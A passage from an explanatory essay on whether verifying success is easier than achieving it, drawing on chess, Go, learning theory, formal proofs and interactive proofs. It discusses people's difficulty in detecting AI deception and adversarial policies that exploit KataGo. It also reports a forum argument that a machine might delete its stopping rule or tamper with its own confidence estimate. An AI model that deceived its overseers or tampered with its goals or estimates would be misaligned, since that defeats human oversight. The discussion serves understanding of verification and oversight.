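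Others objected that checking only has to be *easier* than making. A refrigerator may have faults that the buyer misses, but she would hardly do better by building her own. People who can't make a chair or a water bottle can still tell whether the chair is comfortable and the bottle is watertight. Wentworth replied that he has often sat at a desk for a long time before noticing that his neck was sore, and then had to work out that the chair, desk and screen were badly positioned. Buyers can check some properties of a chair, but usually not everything that matters to them.

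People can tolerate a sore neck if it saves them from building their own furniture, but Wentworth is worried about AI systems that could kill people. If survival depends on even one property that people can't check, such as whether the system is deceiving them, being able to check the others isn't enough. One reply was that deception takes many forms, and that developers who caught the simpler ones could change how they train their systems. That would help only if a system capable of the subtler forms also tended to show the simpler ones.

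## Can someone win without anyone being able to tell?

People understandably have trouble checking a refrigerator or a piece of research, because nobody has written down exactly what makes either one good. But even in chess, where the rules are exact, two players can carry on with a game that has already ended.

### Games that end before anyone notices

Under the laws of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a game is a draw as soon as neither player can checkmate the other by any series of legal moves. FIDE calls this a dead position. The simplest example is a board with only the two kings on it.

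Prokopova, in *Dead Position*, gives arbiters two less obvious examples. In one, many pieces are still on the board, but White ends the game with a pawn move that leaves every pawn stuck and each king shut in on its own side. In the other, White gives check with a knight. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the queen, and White must then take the queen with the king. Black then has no legal move but is not in check, which is stalemate, another kind of draw. Since no other sequence was possible, the game ended with the knight's move, even if White runs out of time a second later.

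Similarly, a player who runs out of time loses if the opponent could have given checkmate by some series of legal moves. Otherwise, the game is a draw. FIDE applies the same rule when a player resigns or makes a second illegal move.

"Any series of legal moves" includes terrible ones, so the question is whether the two players could reach checkmate if the loser helped, even if the winner couldn't force it. Chess problemists call such a mate a helpmate. This is like the host's puzzle about her guests rather than the game against Ben, because "there is a move" never alternates with "for every reply".

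A single sequence of moves that ends in mate proves that mate is possible. Yim (2026) uses this in *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* to show that a game can last 17,697 moves, counting White's and Black's separately. A known game of that length ends in checkmate. None of its earlier positions was dead, because the rest of the game leads from each of them to mate.

Proving that a mate is impossible requires ruling out every sequence of moves. The direct method is to list the positions that can arise in one move, then the positions that can arise from those, and so on until nothing new appears. The process always finishes, because chess has a finite number of positions, but the list may be far too long to write down.

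Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2020), in *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems*, proved that deciding whether a helpmate exists on an *n* × *n* board is PSPACE-complete. Even a successful sequence may be too long to serve as a short certificate, since getting from one position to another on a large board can take exponentially many moves. Brunner and colleagues point out that deciding whether a game is already a draw is therefore PSPACE-complete too. Recognising checkmate is easy on a board of any size, but recognising that a game is already drawn is as hard as recognising a won position in Hex.

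On the ordinary board, the difficulty turned out to be manageable. Ambrona (2022) reports in *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* that chess websites had treated the problem as intractable and did not apply the rule strictly. He wrote a program that looks for a helpmate or proves that there is none, and ran it on more than three billion games from the website Lichess. By November 2025 the collection had grown to 7.3 billion games. Ambrona reports in *D3-Chess* that in 184,936 of them, about one in 39,500, a player had lost on time to an opponent who could not possibly have given mate. Under the rule, those games should have been draws.

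In most of these positions, either very few moves are left or a wall of pawns blocks the board. A forum post about the program, *Unwinnability analyzer*, mentions a subtler case, where Black can open the blocked position with a capture, but the capture stalemates White.

The result can also depend on whose time runs out. The documentation of a later version, *CHA-Solver*, describes a real game in which each side had a king, a bishop and five locked pawns. White ran out of time, and the website gave Black the win. Black could not have mated White even with White's help, so the game should have been a draw. But White could have mated Black with Black's help, so White should have won if Black had run out of time.

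Ambrona's 2022 paper claims that the algorithm is complete, meaning it can settle every position. According to the later documentation, however, the program has settled every legal position anyone has given it, but nobody has proved that it always will. If it reaches a limit on the number of positions it may examine, it gives no answer, so the answers it does give can still be trusted.

In these games, somebody could have worked out the right result, but nobody did at the time. FIDE could have avoided this by making the result depend on what people notice, as it does with the clock. A player's time counts as having run out only when the arbiter sees it or a player makes a valid claim. But a dead position ends the game immediately, even if both players keep playing.

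### Counting the score in Go

In Go, it can take skill to tell who has won even after both players agree that the game is over. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. A group of stones is captured when the opponent occupies every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

A game of Go between experienced players usually ends with some dead stones on the board, which their owner could not save if play continued. The players take these stones off before counting, without playing on to capture them. To know which stones are dead, you have to know how the fighting around them would turn out, which amounts to recognising won positions on parts of the board. So two beginners may finish a game and be unable to tell who won.

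The Tromp–Taylor rules, which many Go programs use, remove the need for judgement. Every stone still on the board counts for its owner, and the points in an empty area count for a player only if the area touches that player's stones and no others. A simple program can do the counting, but a player has to capture dead stones to remove them from the board.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to exploit this in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play against KataGo repeatedly and learn whatever worked.

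The adversary took a small corner, let KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scattered some weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo rated its position as winning and passed, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. The adversary's corner contained none of KataGo's stones, so all of it counted. KataGo's much larger area still had the adversary's stones in it, so the empty points there counted for neither player, and the adversary won.

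FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that KataGo was right in a way, because it could easily have captured most of those stones and won by a wide margin. But it passed instead, giving up the chance to turn a winning position into a win.

The adversary won 99.9% of its games this way when KataGo played its first choice of move without looking ahead. At that setting, KataGo was still about as strong as a top-100 European player. The adversary won 88% when KataGo examined eight positions per move, provided that it could predict exactly how KataGo would search. The trick stopped working with slightly more search, because KataGo can detect the loss by looking only two passes ahead. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. The adversary also loses to human amateurs.

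Some Go players did not think the original result should count. In the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, commenters argued over whether humans use the rules the game was scored by, since a human scorer would have removed the weak stones and given KataGo the win. But KataGo had trained and was playing under computer rules. Both sides could agree about what was on the board and what would have happened if play had continued, but they disagreed about which of the two should decide the winner.

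That objection does not apply to the next attack, for which Wang and colleagues kept the rule against passing and trained a new adversary. It learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour even on a fast home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

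In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end. Often the estimate fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring. Players, including professionals, had been using KataGo since 2019 to find out who was ahead in their games, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had noticed the weakness. Yet the trick isn't hard to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

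KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. This worked against the original adversary, but new versions of the adversary, trained further, won again. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move. After more defensive training, another won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

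KataGo can win nearly every game without always being able to tell who is winning. A perfect player could always tell, but KataGo is far from perfect, and its judgement is reliable mainly in positions that come up when strong players try to beat each other. The new adversary, like the first one, loses to amateurs, so a strong opponent would have little reason to play like it.

### Right in the end, without knowing when

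In chess and Go, a better judge could have pointed out the mistake. In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who wanted to know how a child could learn a grammar from examples, described a kind of success that the learner can never detect, however clever it is.

Gold's idea works as well with numbers as with sentences. A teacher chooses a set of whole numbers and reads out its members one at a time. She may use any order and repeat numbers as often as she likes, but she must eventually read out every member. After each number, the learner guesses what the whole set is. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold called this identification in the limit.

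Suppose the learner knows only that the set is finite and contains at least one number. After each number, it can guess that the set is exactly the numbers heard so far. If the set is {3, 5, 8} and the teacher begins 5, 3, 5, 8, the guesses are {5}, {3, 5}, {3, 5} and {3, 5, 8}. The last guess is right, and nothing the teacher reads out afterwards will change it. The same method works for every finite set, because the teacher must eventually read out all its members.

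But the learner never knows that it has finished, since the next number could always be 12. No other learner can do better. Suppose one hears a list of numbers and announces that the set is definitely {3, 5, 8}. The teacher could have read out the same list if her set had been {3, 5, 8, 12} and she was saving 12 for later. The learner would then have made the same announcement and been wrong.

A learner that follows this method can never confirm that it has succeeded, although it will always discover a mistake, because the teacher will eventually read out a number missing from its guess.

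The teacher can tell when the learner has succeeded because she knows which set she chose. Sometimes nobody can tell. Although no algorithm can solve the halting problem, a machine can get the right answer in the limit by running the program, answering "it runs forever" for as long as it keeps running, and switching to "it stops" if it ever does. The machine changes its answer at most once and is eventually right about every program. If the program never stops, the machine is right from the start, but nobody can tell this from its answer, because it would give the same answer about a program that was going to stop next year.

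### One set too many

If the teacher may choose any finite set of whole numbers or the set of all whole numbers, no learner can learn every possible choice in the limit.

To see why, suppose some learner could. The teacher repeats 0 until the learner guesses {0}, which must happen eventually because {0} is one of the possible sets and the learner succeeds with all of them. She then repeats 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, then 2 until it guesses {0, 1, 2}, and so on. Each wait is finite for the same reason. If she continues forever, she reads out every whole number, so she has been describing the infinite set all along. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times and never settled on that set, which contradicts the assumption.

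The argument holds however the learner works, so unlimited computing power would not help. The infinite set is easy to learn by itself, since a learner who always guesses "all the whole numbers" gets it right immediately, but that learner is wrong about every finite set. The difficulty is that after any finite number of examples, the learner has to choose between a finite set and an infinite set that fit them equally well. Any other infinite set of whole numbers would cause the same problem.

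A different kind of evidence removes this obstacle. Suppose the teacher goes through all the whole numbers in some order and says whether each one belongs to the set. The learner can guess "all the whole numbers" until she mentions one that does not belong, and after that guess the set containing only the members she has named so far. If the set is all the whole numbers, the first guess is right and never changes. If the set is finite, she will eventually mention a number outside it, and once she has also named all its members, the guess is right and stays right. The learner can now succeed with every set on the list, though it still never knows when it has succeeded.

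How much that matters depends on how the guesses are used. If each wrong guess costs a penny, a learner that is right in the limit pays a finite total, though nobody can say in advance how much. If the learner has only one chance to act on its guess, being right eventually may be of little use.

### The machine that keeps checking

The online post *A Little Puzzle about Termination* asks how a machine that can never be certain it has succeeded could ever stop working. The puzzle comes from a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count and test them again, and acquire more equipment for further tests. Each test would make it slightly more confident. If the machine had nothing better to do and the tests had no relevant downside, it would go on testing.

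Even if the machine only had to be 99% sure that it had made the paperclips, it seems it could never be certain that it was 99% sure, and would have to check that instead. But we routinely write programs that stop, so there must be a mistake in this reasoning.

The author answers that the machine has to *be* 99% sure, but does not have to *know* that it is. If it is programmed to stop when its estimate passes 99%, it will stop then, whether or not it also assesses that estimate. In the same way, a thermostat turns off the heating at 20 degrees without checking whether it has measured 20 degrees.

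This answer deals with the regress, but the machine still isn't certain of having made the paperclips. One commenter pointed out that if a reasoner follows the rules of probability and begins with some doubt, no finite amount of evidence can bring the doubt to zero. For example, if the odds of success are 9 to 1 and each successful test doubles them, they become 18 to 1, then 36 to 1. A machine that stops at 99% confidence will therefore sometimes stop too early. Doubt remains even when the win condition is exact and decidable. Another participant noted that a machine whose task is to calculate π to ten decimal places could also go on checking forever, since it might have made a mistake in the calculation or in the check.

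Others suggested giving the machine a penalty for each test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the paperclips are faulty, each test has an even chance of catching a fault, and catching one is worth 100 times the penalty. The first test is then worth 5 times the penalty. If the paperclips keep passing, a second test is worth about 2.6 times the penalty, a third about 1.4 times and a fourth about 0.7 times. So the machine should stop after three tests, leaving about a 1.4% chance that the paperclips are faulty. This seems the most sensible reply for ordinary work, and it is roughly how people decide when to stop checking whether they have locked the door. But it does not refute Bostrom, who was describing a case where testing carries no relevant penalty.

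Another objection was that after a few photographs of the table, the machine's main doubt would be whether the objects were what its user meant by paperclips, rather than whether they were there. More photographs can't resolve that doubt, so a well-designed machine would ask the user. Somebody replied that it would ask, but if it wanted as much confidence as possible, it would then find something else to do that made it slightly more confident.

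The instruction to stop at 99% is also less secure if the machine can rewrite its own program. A commenter pointed out that the instruction may conflict with the machine's goal. If the goal is to maximise the chance of having made 32 paperclips, carrying on is a better plan than stopping at 99%, so the machine has a reason to delete the instruction. One could make reaching 99% the goal instead, but then tampering with the estimate might be easier for the machine than making good paperclips.

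## In mathematics, is recognising a proof the same ability as finding one?

The machine with the paperclips could always run another test. A mathematical proof is supposed to make further tests unnecessary, and a simple program can check one that is written out in full detail.

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact language. Each statement must either be a starting assumption, such as an axiom, or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. Here is a short one about the host's guests, in English rather than symbols:

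1. If Ann comes, Cal comes. (assumption)
2. If Cal comes, Ben does not come. (assumption)
3. Ann comes. (assumption)
4. Cal comes. (from 1 and 3)
5. Ben does not come. (from 2 and 4)

Lines 4 and 5 both use the rule that "if P, then Q" and P together give Q. A checker only has to compare the wording of each line with that of earlier ones. She doesn't need to know who Ann is or have any ideas. A computer can check a proof with millions of lines in the same way.

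### Knowing when to give up

A program can check any formal proof, so generate and test works here. A computer that checks every string of symbols, shortest first, will eventually find a proof if one exists. Having a proof is therefore a confirmable property.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in the standard language of logic, whether it has a proof. The blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) quotes Turing's claim that there is no machine which, given any formula U, "will eventually say whether U is provable".

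No algorithm can determine whether any given statement is provable, because it could then be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For any program, one can write a statement that describes a machine running it and says "if a machine works like this, it will stop". If the program stops after 500 steps, a proof can follow it through those steps. If the program never stops, the statement doesn't follow from the description, so it has no proof. The statement is therefore provable exactly when the program stops.

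Gödel had already shown in 1931 that the usual axioms for arithmetic leave some statements neither provable nor disprovable. His theorem by itself doesn't rule out a machine that recognises such statements. Turing pointed out that his own result was different because it does rule out such a machine.

It also follows that nobody can calculate how long to search. Suppose a program could take any statement and calculate a length within which it must have a proof if it is provable. A computer could then check every string up to that length and, if none was a proof, report that the statement had no proof. This would decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. So a searcher who gives up on statements of *n* symbols after checking every string of up to, say, 10 to the power 10ⁿ symbols will miss the proofs of some provable statements. The same is true of any other limit a computer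 can calculate.

### Gödel's letter

Mathematicians don't need proofs that are too long for anyone to write down. Gödel (1956) asked John von Neumann in a letter how hard it is to find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length.

A machine can always decide whether a formula *F* has a proof of *n* symbols, since there are only finitely many strings of that length to check. Gödel wrote ψ(*F*, *n*) for the number of steps this takes, and φ(*n*) for the largest value of ψ(*F*, *n*) over all formulas. He wanted to know how fast φ(*n*) grows for the best possible machine. He said one could show that it grows at least in proportion to *n*.

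If the number of steps a machine needs to determine whether a statement has a proof of length *n* grew no faster than *k*·*n*, or even *k*·*n*², for some constant *k*, Gödel thought the consequences would be "of the greatest importance". A machine could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Mathematicians could choose an *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof of that length, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further.

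For example, a proof as long as a very long novel might have *n* = 1,000,000 symbols. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the number of strings of that length has about 1.7 million digits. But if the machine needed only *n*² steps, it would finish in 10¹², or about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second. This wouldn't rule out a longer proof, but one could run the machine again with a larger *n*.

Gödel thought such a machine was quite possible. He knew of nothing that forced φ(*n*) to grow faster than *k*·*n*, and other finite problems were already known to have methods that save about as much work compared with trying every possibility. He wondered whether testing if a number is prime was another such problem, and in 2002 it was shown to be one.

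In *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, Urquhart (2010) writes that the letter came to light around 1989 and that its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. A proof of length *n* is a certificate that such a proof exists, so if P = NP, φ(*n*) grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, though that power might be too high for a machine to replace mathematicians.

Gödel's machine only answers yes or no. A slightly more flexible machine could determine whether there is a proof that begins with given symbols. A mathematician could use it to spell out a proof one symbol at a time, as the host did with her guest list. She would then have a correct proof that she might not understand.

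### Proofs written for people

Mathematicians rarely write formal proofs. They leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, describes a standard view that a proof is rigorous if and only if one can routinely translate it into a formal proof. He says that nearly all mathematicians hold this view, though philosophers have criticised it heavily.

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, say that checking a proof and constructing one each involve the other. A reader may have to prove minor results to fill in missing steps, and a writer checks parts of the proof while constructing it. Selden and Selden still think constructing is harder, because more ideas have to come to mind at the right time. A reader can mostly go from the first line to the last, while a writer often has to work out the end before the middle.

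Researchers tested how well eight American undergraduates could check proofs a few weeks into a course on writing them. Each undergraduate read four short arguments, written by students from an earlier year, for this theorem: for any positive whole number *n*, if *n*² is a multiple of 3, then so is *n*.

Only one argument was a proof. It uses the fact that a number that isn't a multiple of 3 has the form 3*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 2, and that the square of either is one more than a multiple of 3. Another argument goes from *n*² = 3*x* to *n*·*n* = 3*x*, and then to the conclusion that 3 divides *n*, without further explanation. The same reasoning would show that if 4 divides *n*² then 4 divides *n*, which is false, since 4 divides 36 but not 6. A third argument starts from the assumption that *n* is a multiple of 3 and works towards the conclusion that *n*² is one too, which is the converse of the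 theorem. The remaining argument was a muddle with separate cases for odd and even numbers.

Eight students each judged four arguments. At the start of the first reading, 15 of the 32 judgements were correct, 8 were wrong, and in 9 cases the student was unsure. Only two students rejected the argument for the converse, and four accepted it. One student said she "liked it" and could see it better than the others. Selden and Selden comment that the students would probably have done about as well by chance. This may be a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite answers were right, but the sample is too small to tell.

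By the end of the interviews, 26 of the 32 judgements were correct. The interviewer, who also taught the course, never told the students which arguments were proofs, but her questions made them look again. One student who had accepted the argument for the converse stopped while explaining it, thought for half a minute and said she didn't think it was a proof. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the students could no longer answer "unsure" at the end.

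Before reading the arguments, the students tried to prove the theorem themselves, and two succeeded. These two were the only ones who noticed that one of the arguments proved the converse. However, one of them had made a false start on her own proof, and she then wrongly saw the same mistake in the muddled argument. Being able to prove the theorem seems to have helped with checking, but two students are not much evidence, and they may just have been better at mathematics.

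Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof, and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

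In *Mathematical proof*, an abstract for a seminar talk, Giaquinto (2016) argues that the data do not support this conclusion. One reason is that people can share a standard and still apply it differently. Two mathematicians may agree that a reader must be able to fill every gap but disagree about whether a particular gap is small enough. Also, a single argument can't show how often mathematicians disagree, especially if it is a borderline case.

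In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the more typical proofs were valid, but the mathematicians disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They also knew that many colleagues might not share their view of these two. This suggests that mathematicians usually agree about ordinary short proofs but are less reliable judges of unusual ones.

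### Too long to referee

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 300 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned 12 referees to the proof. After four years, the head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. They had found no serious mistake, but they had run out of energy to continue checking. The journal published the proof in 2005.

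Hales had meanwhile begun a project to turn the whole argument into a formal proof. He and about 20 collaborators finished in 2014, after 11 years. Most of that time went into writing the formal proof, because they had to supply every step that the original left to the reader. Once they had written it, computers could check it.

A formal proof is easy to check, but someone has to write it first. For Kepler's conjecture, this took longer than the referees had spent on the original proof. So a mathematician who finds an ordinary proof has done only part of the work needed for a mechanical check.

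### Proofs from machines

AI systems have recently made the translation much faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like P versus NP, is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by speeding up without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says an internal system proved that it can. The company published a written proof and a formal version in Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs.

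According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write it in Lean. The Clay Institute had not accepted the result at the time. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research. Gödel's machine would have created a similar situation, in which mathematicians have good reason to accept a proof but can't explain why the theorem is true.

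When a proof has no formal version, mathematicians have to read it themselves. In February 2026 OpenAI tried its model on ten research problems from First Proof, a test that professional mathematicians set for AI systems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In a second round, the best model got "six or seven" of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

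Then, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model had produced them during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Each result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

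Some did, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. A formal check catches this kind of mistake, because a line with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the line before. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

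The withdrawn and revised manuscripts together make up about 2% of the total. This figure counts only the problems that somebody found almost immediately, so it isn't an estimate of how many manuscripts contain mistakes. Few people are qualified to look for the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. He expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

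Independent checking was still patchy in late November. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The article also describes corrections to other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

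Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean proof, however many a model produces. The manuscript for each of the other results may take a specialist days or weeks to read, so a model that needs only a few hours per result can easily produce more than specialists can check. More convincing prose would not solve this problem, and might make errors harder to spot.

OpenAI's model also differs from the machine that Gödel had in mind. If Gödel's machine found no proof of a million symbols, there would be none of that length, whereas OpenAI's model can miss a short proof that exists. Sutherland wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. That list would be some evidence of how good the model is, but mathematicians couldn't use it to decide which problems to give up on.

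### Proving the right statement

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and any extra assumptions the proof uses. A reader can use Lean to list the axioms, to check that nobody has added one that makes the theorem trivial. Lean might contain a bug, but the part that does the final checking is fairly small, and other programs can repeat its work.

The check doesn't show whether the result is new or interesting. After OpenAI announced a set of results in August 2026, for example, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. More basically, the check doesn't show whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

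Hales's team stated Kepler's conjecture in roughly this form, using balls of radius 1:

For every packing *V* there is a number *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a ball of radius *r* around the origin contains at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² points of *V*.

To see that this is Kepler's claim, a reader has to know that *V* is the set of the balls' centres, which must be at least 2 apart. A large ball of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of a small ball of radius 1, so if the small balls fill a fraction *d* of the space, the large ball holds about *d*·*r*³ of them. Since π/√18 is about 0.7405, the statement limits *d* to about 74%. The term *cr*² allows for effects near the large ball's surface.

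Suppose someone had mistakenly defined a packing as a set of points at least 3 apart. Balls of radius 1.5 around those points would not overlap, so comparing volumes would show that a large ball of radius *r* contains at most about 0.30*r*³ points. The theorem would be true and easy to prove, and the computer would accept the proof, but the theorem would have nothing to do with how tightly oranges can be stacked.

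Some mistakes are discovered because they make the statement impossible to prove. If the definition had allowed points only 1 apart, for example, the statement would have been false. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove. For example, any statement about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is true, because there are no such numbers.

Mistakes can also come from the formal language. When Lean subtracts one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another, it gives 0 if the answer would otherwise be negative. Lean will accept a proof that some natural number *n* satisfies *n* − 1 = *n*, since 0 does. This convention is convenient for programmers and harmless to people who remember it, but someone who reads the formula as ordinary arithmetic will think Lean has proved something absurd.

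For the Navier–Stokes problem, the exact statement being proved matters. The Clay Institute's official description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would count as a solution. In A and B, smooth flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts on the fluid. In C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved C and D, with a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth force that sets it moving.

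To know whether this solves the official problem, a checker has to confirm that the Lean version requires the force to be smooth. If it allowed a force that was infinite at some point, a breakdown would be no surprise, and a proof of it could be valid without solving the problem. A correct proof of C and D would solve the official problem, but it would not settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

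No program can fully settle whether a formal statement matches an idea in someone's head, because the idea isn't written in a formal language. But people can test the match by trying to prove simple facts from the definitions. Trying to prove that Kepler's packings include the greengrocer's arrangement, for example, would have exposed the mistake about points 3 apart. People can also separate the person who looks for the proof from the person who writes the formal statement, and have the statement written first, so that the task can't be made easier by changing it.

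This usually takes much less work than reading the proof. For Kepler's conjecture, it means reading one line and a few definitions instead of 300 pages and the computer calculations. In newer areas of mathematics, though, a one-line theorem may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change what the theorem means.

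## Can a machine confirm a success that it cannot check for itself?

A machine can confirm a claim about infinitely many cases by checking a general proof that covers them all. Computers checked the proof of Kepler's conjecture this way, since there are infinitely many ways to arrange oranges and no machine could examine each one. If there is no such proof, a machine can sometimes get a reliable answer by questioning a stronger machine that it doesn't trust, but some true claims can't be confirmed by either method.

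### A sum too long to add up

The first 10¹⁰⁰ odd numbers add up to exactly 10²⁰⁰. A computer that did a billion additions a second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to confirm this by adding, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

Small cases suggest a pattern: 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², then adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². So if the pattern holds for one number, it holds for the next. Since it holds for 1, it holds for every *n*, and setting *n* = 10¹⁰⁰ gives the answer.

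A computer can check a formal version of this proof in a fraction of a second, however large *n* is. The check relies on the principle of induction, which hardly anyone doubts. The principle is that if something is true of 1, and whenever it is true of one whole number it is also true of the next, then it is true of every whole number from 1 up.

Checking examples cannot replace the proof. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime number for every *n* from 0 to 39, but for *n* = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

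General proofs can also show who wins a game that nobody could finish. In the game with counters, leaving a multiple of four wins from any starting number, even one with 100 digits, because the argument for each multiple of four relies only on the multiple before it. But such a proof needs a pattern, and most chess positions have no known pattern. It may then help to ask somebody who claims to know the answer.

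### Testing a claim with a coin

Two graphs (networks of points and lines) have the same structure if you can relabel the points of one to get the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six lines, with two at each point, but no relabelling turns one into the other.

It can be hard to see whether two networks with thousands of points have the same structure. If they do, a relabelling of the points that turns one network into the other is a certificate. If they don't, the obvious way to prove it is to rule out every relabelling, and even six points have 720. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson noted in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that nobody knew of a short certificate that two networks differ, but they found another way to prove it.

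In their method, a prover, who may have unlimited computing power, claims that the two networks differ. The verifier doesn't trust him and has to work in polynomial time. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels at random, and shows him the result. He has to say which network she started from.

If the networks really differ, a strong enough prover can always tell which one was shuffled. If they have the same structure, the shuffled network is equally likely to have come from either, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover passes all 20 rounds with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

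If a friend claims that two brands of cola taste different, you can test the claim even if they taste identical to you. You pour one where your friend can't see and ask which it is. After 20 right answers, you have good reason to believe there is a difference, though you still can't taste it.

An interactive proof is any exchange of this kind that meets two requirements. If the claim is true, an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier. If it is false, no prover can convince her except with a small probability, however clever or dishonest he is. This guarantee depends on the prover being unable to see or predict the coin tosses. A wrong answer shows only that this prover has failed, because the networks may differ even if he can't tell them apart.

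Goldreich and colleagues point out that the verifier's random coin tosses are essential. If the prover could predict every question, he could write out the whole conversation beforehand, and the transcript would be an ordinary certificate. The small chance of error matters too, because interactive proofs that never accept a false claim work only for problems in NP, which already have short certificates.

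### Being convinced without learning how

Suppose a prover knows how to relabel one network to get another, and wants to prove that they have the same structure without revealing the relabelling. In a protocol by Goldreich and colleagues, he makes a shuffled copy of one network and shows it to the verifier. She tosses a coin to choose one of the two original networks, and he has to show how the copy matches it. They repeat this with a new copy each time.

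If the originals have different structures, no copy can match both, so he fails at least half the time. If they have the same structure, he always succeeds. He never matches the same copy with both originals, because that would reveal how the originals match each other. The verifier sees only shuffled versions of one original or the other, which she could have made herself. She therefore becomes convinced that the two networks have the same structure without getting any better at matching them.

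This is a zero-knowledge proof. Goldreich and colleagues showed that every problem in NP has one if secure encryption exists. Someone with an acceptable guest list for 300 people could convince the host that such a list exists without helping her find it. The proof would be like the photograph of Maisy's open safe, but much harder to fake.

### Telling a weak player that a position is won

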